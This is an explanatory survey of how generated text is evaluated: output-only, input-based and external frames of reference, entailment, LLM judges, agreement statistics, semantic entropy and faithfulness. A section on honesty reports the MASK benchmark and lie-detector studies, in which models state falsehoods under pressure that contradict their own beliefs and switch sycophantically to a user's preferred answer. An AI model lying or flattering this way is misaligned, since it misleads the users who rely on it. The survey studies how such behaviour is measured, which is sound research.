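# Frames of reference in judging generated text: the output alone, its input, and external knowledge

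## What a judgement of quality compares the text with

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write, such as those that summarise articles, translate, answer questions or turn tables of figures into sentences. Since the arrival of large language models, these programs can produce almost any kind of prose on request. People who build or use them need to tell good output from bad. They can have human readers score the text, run an automatic metric (a formula or program that turns a text into a number), or have another language model grade it.

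An evaluator can make a few of these judgements from the text alone, such as whether a word is misspelled. Most require comparing the text with something else. A reader who calls a summary accurate has compared it with the article, with what she knows about the subject, or perhaps with a summary somebody else wrote, and her verdict can depend on which she used. The *frame of reference* of a judgement is what the evaluator compares the output with, if anything.

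### One passage, several verdicts

Suppose a system receives a short passage as its *input*, the material from which it has to produce its output:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it.

The year is wrong. The tower opened in 1889, though the part about the company is true. If a user wants a statement about the tower, the system might produce any of these:

- A: "It opened in 1899."
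- B: "It opened in 1889."
- C: "Eiffel's company built it in Paris."
- D: "Eiffel's company built it in Lyon."

If the user wants a question instead, perhaps for a quiz, it might produce one of these:

- Q1: "When did the Eiffel Tower open?"
- Q2: "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?"
- Q3: "When did it open?"

Whether A is better than B depends on what the reader compares them with. Someone who has only the two sentences cannot choose, since they differ by a single digit and are equally good English. With the passage to hand, a reader will pick A, and with an encyclopedia, B. None of them is mistaken. An archivist who wants to know what an old document contains, including its errors, has good reason to prefer A, while a teacher preparing a lesson on Paris wants B.

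The same thing happens with the other outputs. The passage names no city, so it gives no reason to prefer C to D, but an encyclopedia does. The passage contains a false answer to Q1 and no answer to Q2, although the tower's height is easy to look up. Q3 is Q1 with a pronoun, and a reader without the passage cannot tell what "it" refers to. We cannot say whether any of the seven outputs is good until we decide what to compare it with.

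### Where the distinction comes from

The current vocabulary for this came from an attempt to find out what researchers had been measuring. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed the 578 papers that the field's specialist conference and workshop published between 2000 and 2019, and kept the 165 that reported an evaluation by people. Those papers contained 478 assessments of some *quality criterion*, the aspect of quality that an evaluation is meant to assess, under 204 different names. The team ignored the names and used the definitions and the questions evaluators had answered to group the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing, which left 71 criteria.

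This was hard because the papers left out so much. Of the 478 assessments, 279 had no definition of the criterion, 311 had no wording of the question, and 98 did not even have a name for the criterion. The figure of 71 deserves some caution for the same reason. When Howcroft and colleagues tested whether their own annotators, working separately, would assign the same criteria to the same papers, agreement was at best 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They attributed this partly to the gaps in the papers and tightened their guidelines afterwards, but another team could well have reached a different count. The finding that the names were unreliable is much safer.

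Part of the confusion was about frames of reference. Some papers that assessed "informativeness" compared the output with the input, while others measured only how much information the output contained. The survey found four meanings for "accuracy". Three were versions of agreement with the input, and the fourth was whether a reader could work out which object a phrase referred to. None was agreement with the facts, which is probably what an outsider would take the word to mean. After the regrouping, 29 assessments concerned whether the content was correct relative to the input, and 8 concerned whether it was correct relative to anything external, perhaps because turning data into text was the field's most common task in those years.

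Newer papers are better at naming the dimensions they evaluate, but many still omit other details. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts. Of these, 98% reported which dimensions they had evaluated, but only around half reported the guidelines they gave evaluators, or any reason for choosing those dimensions.

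### Twenty-seven groups of criteria

In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, a companion paper to the survey, Belz, Mille and Howcroft proposed describing what a criterion assesses by three properties, without relying on its name.

One way to classify quality criteria is by the type of quality they assess. For a *correctness* criterion, we can state in advance when an output is as good as it can get. For example, a text is perfectly grammatical when it has no grammatical errors. A *goodness* criterion, such as fluency, has no such maximum, because even a text without visible faults might still flow better. Whether a *feature* is desirable depends on the use. Humour, for example, suits a generated story but not a nursing report.

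Judgements also differ in whether they assess the output's form, its content, or both together. Grammaticality concerns only form, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense.

The remaining property is the frame of reference, where Belz and colleagues distinguish three cases and give an example of each. Poeticness is a quality of the output in its own right, so an evaluator considers only the text. Answerability is a quality of the output relative to the input, the degree to which the input can answer a question that the system has generated. Factual accuracy is a quality of the output relative to something outside the system, here a source of knowledge about the real world.

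Each of the three properties has three options, which gives 27 groups. Three of these groups have the same type (correctness) and aspect (content) and differ only in frame. In the first, an evaluator would ask whether the text contradicts itself; in the second, whether it matches the input; and in the third, whether it matches some external source.

The classification is based on whether the evaluation procedure consults anything besides the output. What the evaluator carries in her head does not count, so rating poeticness counts as judging the output alone, even though the rater may be silently comparing the text with every poem she has ever read. This convention is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what "consults" means.

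Besides facts, the 2020 paper lists a person's individual writing style as a possible external frame, as well as a larger system in which the text generator is one component. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) made comparison with human-written target outputs a separate fourth frame.

### What is assessed and how

The frame belongs to the criterion, to *what* an evaluation assesses. *How* it does so is a separate matter, and Belz and colleagues divide it into two layers:

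- quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure
- evaluation measure + experimental design = evaluation method

The mode consists of three choices. An evaluation can be objective (counting or timing something) or subjective (asking for an opinion). It can be absolute (assessing outputs from one system at a time) or relative (comparing outputs from several systems side by side). It can also be extrinsic (measuring the output's effect on something else, such as a reader's success at a task) or intrinsic (not measuring such an effect). The experimental design is everything else a person would need to know to run the study, including the number of outputs, the number and kind of evaluators, the rating scale and the instructions.

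Evaluations that look quite different can share a criterion, as in two examples from the 2025 taxonomy. In one study, eight people booked flights by talking to a dialogue system, and the researchers logged how long each dialogue took. In the other, 200 paid participants did search tasks with two search algorithms, and the researchers compared the times. In both studies, the better system is the one that lets its user finish sooner.

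Extrinsic evaluation and an external frame of reference are independent of each other, despite their similar names. Gatt and Belz (2008) measured how long people took to read a description. Reading time is an extrinsic measurement because it records an effect on the reader, but it was used to assess how easily the text reads, which is a quality of the text in its own right. Forrest and colleagues (2018) asked readers to report how easy they found a text. The 2020 classification puts both studies in the same group, out of 27.

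For the Eiffel Tower statements, a criterion might be agreement with established facts about the tower. Three historians could score B from 1 to 5, or two hundred volunteers with access to an encyclopedia could choose between A and B. These two methods would differ a lot in cost and noise, but they would use the same frame of reference.

The criterion and the experimental design are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The wording of the question put to evaluators is part of the design, but it is also the best evidence of which criterion they applied. When a paper's name for a criterion, its definition and its question are inconsistent, Belz and colleagues identify the criterion from the question. A careless change to the design can therefore change the criterion as well, and the 2020 paper left open how researchers should prevent that.

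### Three papers that measured "fluency"

Three papers from 2020 that reported human scores for "fluency" illustrate the naming problem. Yu and colleagues said only that evaluators judged the fluency of questions. Van de Cruys asked whether a poem was grammatical and syntactically well-formed. Pan and colleagues defined a fluent question as one that follows the grammar and also accords "with the correct logic".

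Belz and colleagues classify fluency as used by Yu and colleagues as goodness of form, and as used by Van de Cruys as correctness of form, both judged on the output alone. The two differ because a sentence can be grammatical and still read badly. Belz and colleagues split fluency as used by Pan and colleagues into three parts: correctness of form, correctness of content in its own right, and correctness of content relative to an external frame.

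Five years later, the 2025 taxonomy, which shares two authors with the earlier one, describes the same definition as grammaticality plus coherence, with no external frame of reference. Both readings are defensible because "correct logic" could mean either that a question is coherent or that it makes sense given how the world is. For example, "In which year did the Eiffel Tower run its first marathon?" is grammatical and reasonably coherent, but a reader has to know that towers can't run to see what is wrong with it. If specialists in classifying criteria can read the definition in two ways, the people who answered the question may have done so too.

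### Tools for comparing texts and comparing judges

Much of the work on frames relies on a few technical ideas.

*Entailment* is a relation between two texts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines it strictly, so that a text entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world in which the text is true. Language technology mostly uses a looser definition. Under the guidelines for a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute (*7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011*, 2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Entailment is directional. "The tower opened in 1899" entails "the tower opened in the nineteenth century", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

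In natural language inference, the task of checking for entailment, a program or person usually chooses among three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which is for a sentence whose truth the text leaves open. The Eiffel passage entails A and contradicts B, which shows that entailment by a false text doesn't establish that a sentence is true. The two definitions can lead to different labels for C. Under the strict one, C is neutral because the passage never mentions Paris. The looser one assumes background knowledge, and a typical reader knows where the Eiffel Tower stands, so she might well label C as entailed. An evaluator who means to compare an output only with its input can let in knowledge of the world this way without noticing.

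An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade another system's output, usually with a score and written comments. The prompt can contain the output alone, or also the input or material from an external source. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges, but 46% of those from 2025 did, slightly more than the 43% that used human evaluation.

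Whether such a judge, or any other metric, can stand in for people is a question for *meta-evaluation*, the testing of metrics. The standard test is *correlation*: the researcher collects the metric's scores and human scores for the same outputs or systems and checks whether they rise and fall together. For human scores $x_i$ and metric scores $y_i$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the Pearson correlation is

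$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Neither depends on the overall level of the scores, so a judge that always gives exactly one point less than the human still gets a correlation of 1.

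Yang and colleagues collected correlations between LLM and human judgements from 70 papers. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, with wide variation.

A correlation between a metric and a human evaluation is only as informative as the match between the criteria they measure. Belz and colleagues point out that researchers seldom justify expecting such a correlation, and assume without saying so that both measure the same thing. Their example is BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences an output shares with human-written target outputs. Many papers have concluded that BLEU does not correlate consistently with fluency. If "fluency" meant something different in each human evaluation, nobody yet knows whether that conclusion is true.

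High correlations can also mislead. The same paper cites studies in which seemingly very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, even where people assessed them separately. The systems that wrote clearly may also have been the ones that preserved the meaning, in which case a metric sensitive to only one criterion would seem to measure both.

When judges hand out labels such as "supported" and "unsupported", researchers more often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

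$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe two obstetricians who each read 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One called 30% of them abnormal, the other 45%, and they agreed on 17, so $p_o = 0.85$. By chance both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, so $p_e = 0.52$. Kappa is then 0.33/0.48, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

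The correction for chance agreement can be severe when one label dominates, as often happens with fairly good systems. If two raters each approve 95 of 100 outputs and agree on 90, they never reject the same output. Chance agreement is 0.905, above the observed 0.90, so kappa is slightly below zero. The correction was milder in the annotation for the study by Mei and colleagues, where agreement on yes/no questions was 81% and kappa was 0.51.

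Mei and colleagues also caution that agreement scores mix different sources of disagreement, such as real differences of opinion and unclear instructions. A difference of frame is another possible source. If one rater checks A and B against the passage and another checks them against an encyclopedia, the first marks A correct and B incorrect, and the second does the opposite. Observed agreement is 0, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is −1, its lowest possible value, although both raters applied their frames correctly.

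## Judging the text alone, or against the same model's other answers and beliefs

In their 2025 taxonomy, Belz and colleagues count a criterion as output-only if an evaluator could score it from the outputs alone. This test sorts most criteria quickly, but a few of the results are odd and raise the question of how much background knowledge an evaluator can use while still judging only the outputs.

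### Five output-only criteria

Humphreys and colleagues (2001) assessed grammaticality by checking 200 of their system's outputs by hand, and found errors in 4% of them. Fluency is harder to define. A fluent text flows, and its reader never has to stop and go back, but it doesn't have to be simple. Readability is how easy a text is to read, so a text can be readable without being fluent. For example, a page of very short sentences that all have the same structure is easy to read but doesn't flow.

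Researchers often score readability with a formula. In Rudolf Flesch's *reading ease* formula from 1948, a higher score means an easier text:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Output C from the Eiffel Tower example, "Eiffel's company built it in Paris", is one sentence of six words and ten syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 6.09 − 141, or about 59.7. Output D, which has the company building it in Lyon, also scores 59.7, because "Lyon" has as many syllables as "Paris". (By the usual reading of the scale, anything below 60 is fairly difficult, which is absurd for a sentence like this. Flesch meant the formula for samples of about a hundred words, where one long word like "company" matters much less.)

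A text can be redundant in form, in content, or in both. Translation systems built on large language models sometimes get stuck repeating a string at the end of their output, and Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the percentage of translations in which this happened. Redundant content is harder to notice because the wording may differ each time. It also includes pointless detail, such as the taxonomy's example of people who close a door using "the doorhandle which was affixed to the door".

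To judge internal consistency, an evaluator compares parts of the text with each other. If the text says that a tower opened in 1889 and later says that it opened in 1899, the evaluator can tell that something is wrong without knowing which year is right. A natural language inference model can automate the check by testing pairs of sentences for contradiction. But the check will miss the error if the text gives the wrong year throughout.

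### Cases that strain the definition

Perplexity looks like another output-only score. It measures how improbable a text is under a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the probabilities of four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.83, as if the model had chosen each token from slightly fewer than three equally likely ones.

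Belz and colleagues class perplexity as external, with the language model as the comparator. This makes sense because a model trained on speech to small children and one trained on court judgments would give very different perplexities for the same sentence.

However, their example of an output-only evaluation of fluency also uses a language model. Resendiz and Klinger (2025) prompted one to rate texts from 1 to 5, and those ratings would presumably change with the model too. The taxonomy's example for internal consistency also relies on a model, a multimodal one that computes how well an image matches the text beside it.

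One way to defend the difference is to separate a comparator from an instrument. A perplexity of 2.83 describes how a text relates to a particular model, which serves as the comparator, and isn't an estimate of fluency. A rating of 4 out of 5 is such an estimate, so it can be wrong, and whatever produced it serves as an instrument. This distinction seems right, but researchers commonly take low perplexity as a sign of natural text, and the model is then an instrument too, perhaps a poor one. Whether the frame is external therefore depends on what the researcher claims to measure, and can't be determined just by listing what went into the calculation.

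Human readers cause the same difficulty. Researchers time people to measure both task completion speed and speed of understanding, but Belz and colleagues class the first as external, because they count the users and their situation as part of the frame, and the second as output-only. Presumably task completion speed is partly about the person, whereas speed of understanding uses the person only to measure the text.

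Grammaticality appears in the taxonomy twice. It is output-only when native speakers judge it by ear, and external, under the name "adherence to syntactic rules", when someone checks the text against a given grammar, whether a program or a book. "Who did Eiffel build it for?" sounds fine to nearly every native speaker, but both the "who" and the final preposition would break the rules of a strict old school grammar. The split is useful here because readers of the results need to know which standard the text failed.

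Semantic correctness fits the output-only category least well. An output is semantically correct to the extent that it is logically sound, puts events in the right order and respects common-sense knowledge about the world. Lindberg and colleagues (2013) had an education specialist assess generated questions this way, and the specialist judged that 66% of them made sense. Belz and colleagues class semantic correctness as output-only and factual truth as external, even though both concern how the world is, apparently because everyone already has common sense but has to look up facts.

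The line between common sense and external knowledge isn't sharp. "The Eiffel Tower is three centimetres tall" contradicts common sense. "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" contradicts the common sense of most adults, though perhaps not of a small child. "It opened in 1899" looks wrong only to people who know the date. An evaluator asked whether output D makes sense could reasonably mark it down, and her score would then depend on a fact the procedure never supplied.

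### Is any judgement free of a frame?

Cases like these suggest a more general objection, which would empty the category altogether:

1. To call a text fluent is to say that it measures up to some norm for how such a text should read.
2. The norm is not in the text.
3. Anyone who applies a norm from outside the text is comparing the text with something outside it.
4. A frame of reference is whatever the evaluator compares the text with.
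5. **So:** every judgement of fluency has a frame beyond the output, and the same goes for the other supposedly output-only criteria.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for fluency or grammar, but it fails for bare measurements, such as the length of a text or the proportion of its words that are distinct. These measurements require no norm until someone adds that, for example, shorter is better. So a few criteria survive the objection, though they are the least interesting ones. Flesch's score looks like a bare measurement but depends on a norm. He fitted its constants, including the 84.6, to graded passages from a school reading test, so they reflect what American schoolchildren of the time could understand.

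Premise 2 also looks true. "I'm after eating my dinner" is ordinary English in Dublin, where it means the speaker has just eaten. Many people elsewhere would have trouble understanding it. The words are the same in both places, so the difference in verdicts must come from something outside the text.

We should reject premise 3. An evaluator needs her knowledge of the language for any judgement, including whether output A agrees with the passage. If that knowledge counted as a frame, every evaluation would have it, and we would still need another term for the difference between checking against a passage and checking against an encyclopedia. A specified comparator, such as the passage, also differs from a shared competence because the researcher can change it and leave everything else the same. If the passage said 1889 instead of 1899, output A would be wrong instead of right, but it would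 be just as fluent.

This reply justifies the output-only category, but only where the competence really is shared. The taxonomy itself includes an external criterion of naturalness, which covers whether a text is natural in a given context or for a given group of speakers. Belz and colleagues point out that a question about an overdrawn bank account is perfectly good English but not a natural thing to say to a six-year-old. If twenty Dubliners rate the sentence about dinner, the criterion is output-only when the researcher asks whether it is fluent and external when she asks whether it is natural for Dubliners. The raters may be doing exactly the same thing in both cases, so a criterion is sometimes called output-only just because nobody wrote down the norm the raters were using.

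That matters little when almost all competent speakers would agree, but more for dialect, poetry and specialist prose. It probably also matters more for LLM judges, because we have less reason to assume that one model's fluency judgments match another's or a human reader's.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Some evaluations compare an answer with other things the same model produces, and need no input, target output or outside source. The taxonomy has no separate frame for this. Belz and colleagues let "output" cover a set of outputs evaluated as a whole, so agreement among a model's answers could count as internal consistency. But for a user who wants to know whether to trust one particular answer, the other answers are a separate reference to compare it with.

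The best-known method of this kind is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed as a way to catch confabulations. By these they mean answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that the same model might well answer differently if someone asked again. The method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten answers.
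2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, in the context of the question, each entails the other. A language model makes these decisions.
3. Estimate the probability $p(c)$ of each meaning $c$ and compute the entropy, $-\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$.

For the last step, a researcher with access to the model's token probabilities adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in each group. Without that access, she can use each group's share of the answers, which worked about as well.

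Suppose a model answers "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" ten times, and six answers mean 1889, three mean 1899 and one means 1887. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be ln 10, about 2.30, if every answer gave a different year, and 0 if they all gave the same one. Answers are grouped by meaning because "1889", "In 1889" and "It opened in 1889" would otherwise count as three different answers, and the model would look uncertain when it had only varied its phrasing.

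Farquhar and colleagues tested this on six open models and five sets of questions. They reported *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for a method in which the model assesses whether its own answer is true.

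The result depends heavily on how step 2 groups the answers. One model, asked when a British television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) stresses that nobody can observe the meanings directly. The estimate therefore rests on a judge's verdicts about pairs of answers, and the judge may make more mistakes with some meanings than with others.

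The more basic limit is that answers can agree and still be wrong. If all ten answers give 1899, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten gave 1889. Farquhar and colleagues set aside errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer was wrong and fifteen further samples all meant the same thing. On two question sets and four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the other, inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the self-consistent errors were selected for a lack of disagreement. A more informative finding is that inconsistent errors became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew, while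 the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this holds for newer models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Results vary a lot on questions that weren't selected this way. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), it reached 0.78 to 0.87 on questions about athletes, where a wrong answer is more likely to be a guess. Even there, larger models gave more consistent answers when they had learned about the athlete, including answers that contained an invented detail.

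One remedy is to ask a different model. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection by combining evidence from inside both models. However, the second model is a source external to the first, though an unusual one.

Semantic entropy varies only the random choice of tokens. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) instead varies the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question. Overall accuracy barely changes, but the answers to individual questions do, an effect the paper calls *prompt multiplicity*. On a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, with a standard deviation across prompts below half a percentage point. Yet Llama2-13B-Chat changed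 its answer to 61% of the questions depending on the prompt, and Llama3-8B-Instruct to 31%.

Ganesh and colleagues classify each question by the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, with a threshold of 0.8. If eight out of ten prompts lead to one answer and two to another, the probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the question counts as random even if the majority answer is correct. If the split is nine to one, the probability is 0.82, and the answer counts as stable. Stable answers can still be wrong, and most errors on TruthfulQA were stable.

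They also conclude that existing hallucination detection methods detect consistency and not correctness, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They ran four methods (semantic entropy was not among them) on three benchmarks and tested across 16 models whether average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, and between correct and incorrect answers. Scores differed by stability in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, and by correctness in 6. So the methods track consistency more reliably, but they do detect some correctness, at least for the older and fairly small models in the study.

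### The model's own beliefs

A model might also make a false statement even though it answers the same question correctly when it isn't under pressure. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the statement with what the model "believes". Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it to say something else.

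This gives two separate comparisons. *Honesty* compares the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and *accuracy* compares its belief with the truth. For the year in which the Eiffel Tower opened, the possibilities include these:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | yes | yes |
| 1889 | 1899 | no | yes |
| 1899 | 1899 | yes | no |
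| 1899 | 1889 | no | no |

In the last row, the model makes a true statement but fails on both counts. This follows from an ordinary idea of lying, under which people can lie by saying something true that they believe is false. *Did you lie?* (2026), a later study of lie detectors, explicitly includes this case in its instructions to an LLM judge.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it (such as a request for a misleading press statement), and neutral questions about the same proposition. The evaluators ask for the model's belief three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. An LLM judge extracts any claim about the proposition from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief about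 the proposition and so can't lie about it. Evasive responses don't count as lies either. Researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they highlight, the rates ranged from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current ones. To check their labels, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

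The more lasting result is probably that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, the Spearman correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. A benchmark that only checks answers against the facts would have shown the larger models improving, and some developers had presented such benchmarks as tests of honesty.

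Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they counted as having beliefs on more examples and had more chances to lie. This wouldn't affect the main point, that accuracy is a bad guide to honesty, but it makes it riskier to conclude that larger models are less honest.

Work from 2026 keeps the basic comparison but establishes the belief differently. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a model's belief is the answer it gives in all five samples when acting as an ordinary helpful assistant. The researchers then discard every question on which the belief is false, because they want to know whether detectors can recover knowledge that the model has. On the remaining questions, every statement that contradicts the belief is also false, so these questions alone can't show whether a detector responds to lying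 or to falsehood.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a model answers science and mathematics questions, then answers them again with a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a certain answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the paper counts this as a sycophantic lie. The switch could also be a change of mind, since a person who hears that a mathematician disagrees with her may sincerely decide that she was wrong. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might change a model's belief.

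The LLM judge in *Did you lie?* infers the model's belief without a separate set of neutral questions, using the conversation, including any written reasoning, and "reasonable assumptions about what a model should know". Those assumptions extend the comparison beyond the system. A judge that assumes any good model knows when the Eiffel Tower opened will treat an honest mistake about the date as a lie.

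A model's written reasoning isn't a safe substitute for its beliefs either. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model's statements matched the conclusions of its reasoning in about 98% of tasks, but its normalized honesty score was only 44.8%. A model can reason its way to a false statement that contradicts its belief, and the statement will still match the reasoning.

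MASK doesn't always use elicited beliefs. In one of its six types of example, the system prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples have no belief questions because the facts are already in the prompt. The evaluator decides whether the model lied by comparing the model's statement with its input.

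## Judging the text against its input

A summary has to agree with the article it summarises, and a weather report written from a table has to agree with the table. Researchers call this agreement *faithfulness*, the degree to which an output contains only what its input supports. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the input is true, so a summary is faithful if it repeats a mistake in the article and unfaithful if it silently corrects it.

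### Support, contradiction and addition

The definition becomes exact once we divide the output into *claims*, small statements that an evaluator can check one at a time. For a claim $c$ and an input $S$, there are three possibilities, which match the three labels of natural language inference:

- support: $S$ entails $c$
- contradiction: $S$ entails not-$c$
- addition: $S$ entails neither

An output is entirely faithful if the input supports every claim in it.

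The Eiffel Tower passage supports output A (1899) and contradicts output B (1889). It also supports the claim in outputs C and D that Eiffel's company built the tower. But the passage doesn't mention a city, so the locations in C (Paris) and D (Lyon) are both additions. C and D are therefore equally unfaithful, although C is true and D is false.

This assumes the strict definition of entailment, since the looser one could allow the tower's location. But a completely strict evaluator couldn't say that the passage contradicts B either, because that requires assuming the tower opened only once, which the passage doesn't say. Without such assumptions, ordinary prose would contradict almost nothing. An evaluator therefore has to allow some background knowledge, and it helps to specify how much (for example, that a building opens once, but not where any particular building stands).

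### The origin in summarisation

The distinction between contradiction and addition comes from a study of news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected five one-sentence summaries for each of 500 BBC articles, four generated by different systems and one that a journalist had written as the article's introduction. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked any words in the summary that the article didn't support. The researchers called an error *intrinsic* if it misrepresented material from the article, and *extrinsic* if it added material from elsewhere.

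Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained an error that all three annotators had marked. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries, and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%. The journalists' own sentences had errors about as often, at 77%, though only 7% had intrinsic errors. This is because a journalist's opening sentence often contains information that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The systems were trained on pairs of articles and opening sentences like these, which in effect taught them to add information. Most of what they added was false, unlike the journalists' additions. The systems are long obsolete, and the error rates reflect the dataset as much as the systems.

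Many researchers now use "intrinsic" to mean contradiction and "extrinsic" to mean addition, but the original examples don't quite fit that usage. One system called the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because it recombined material from the article, but they noted that the article doesn't confirm whether he was one. By the definitions above, that makes it an addition. Another system called him Nigel Goldsmith, which they classed as extrinsic because the article never mentions a Nigel. But the article does give his first name, so the claim contradicts it. The original labels depend on where the wrong material came from, whereas support, contradiction and addition describe how a claim relates logically to the input. Papers that report "intrinsic hallucination" rates may be using the term in either sense.

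### Omissions, precision and recall

An output can be perfectly faithful and still leave out most of what matters. An *omission* is the reverse of an addition, something in the input that the output doesn't express. Two standard measures separate the two failures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the output that the input supports}}{\text{all claims in the output}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in the input that the output expresses}}{\text{all facts in the input}}$$

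Suppose a system writes, "Eiffel's company built it in Paris, and it opened in 1899." This sentence contains three claims (the builder, the city and the year), and the passage supports two of them, so precision is 2/3. The passage contains two facts and the output includes both, so recall is 1. Output A, which gives only the year, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Faithfulness corresponds to precision, so A is more faithful but less informative.

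Low recall isn't always a fault. In their 2025 taxonomy, Belz and colleagues define the absence of omissions and the absence of additions as a pair, typically for tasks in which the output should express all and only the content of the input. In one of their examples, González Corbelle and colleagues (2022) found omissions in 160 of 272 automatically written weather forecasts. It is reasonable to count these as errors if every item in the data was supposed to appear. Counting omissions this way would make little sense for news summaries, because a summary that omitted nothing would be about as long as the article. A story written from a one-line prompt is also supposed to add content.

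The pairing assumes that when input and output should have the same content, any difference between them must be an error in one direction or the other. But a task can require the output to contain *only* what is in the input without requiring *all* of it, as summarizing an article does. In the taxonomy's own worked example, a system writes highlights from long descriptions of holiday accommodation. Belz and colleagues count additions as errors but consider it unsuitable to count omissions, because highlights aren't meant to cover everything. This departs from the rule as they state it, but it seems right.

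Some definitions of faithfulness require a text to cover its input as well as be supported by it. Wang and colleagues (2020), whom Belz and colleagues quote in their earlier classification, require a sentence to contain only information that the table supports and to cover as much of the table as possible. Output A would lose marks under that definition for what it leaves out.

### Three methods of checking

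The simplest automatic method is entailment scoring. A natural language inference model receives the input and the output, and the probability it assigns to "entailment" is the score. In summarization, the article has to entail the summary, not the reverse, because a summary that entailed the whole article would have to contain everything in it.

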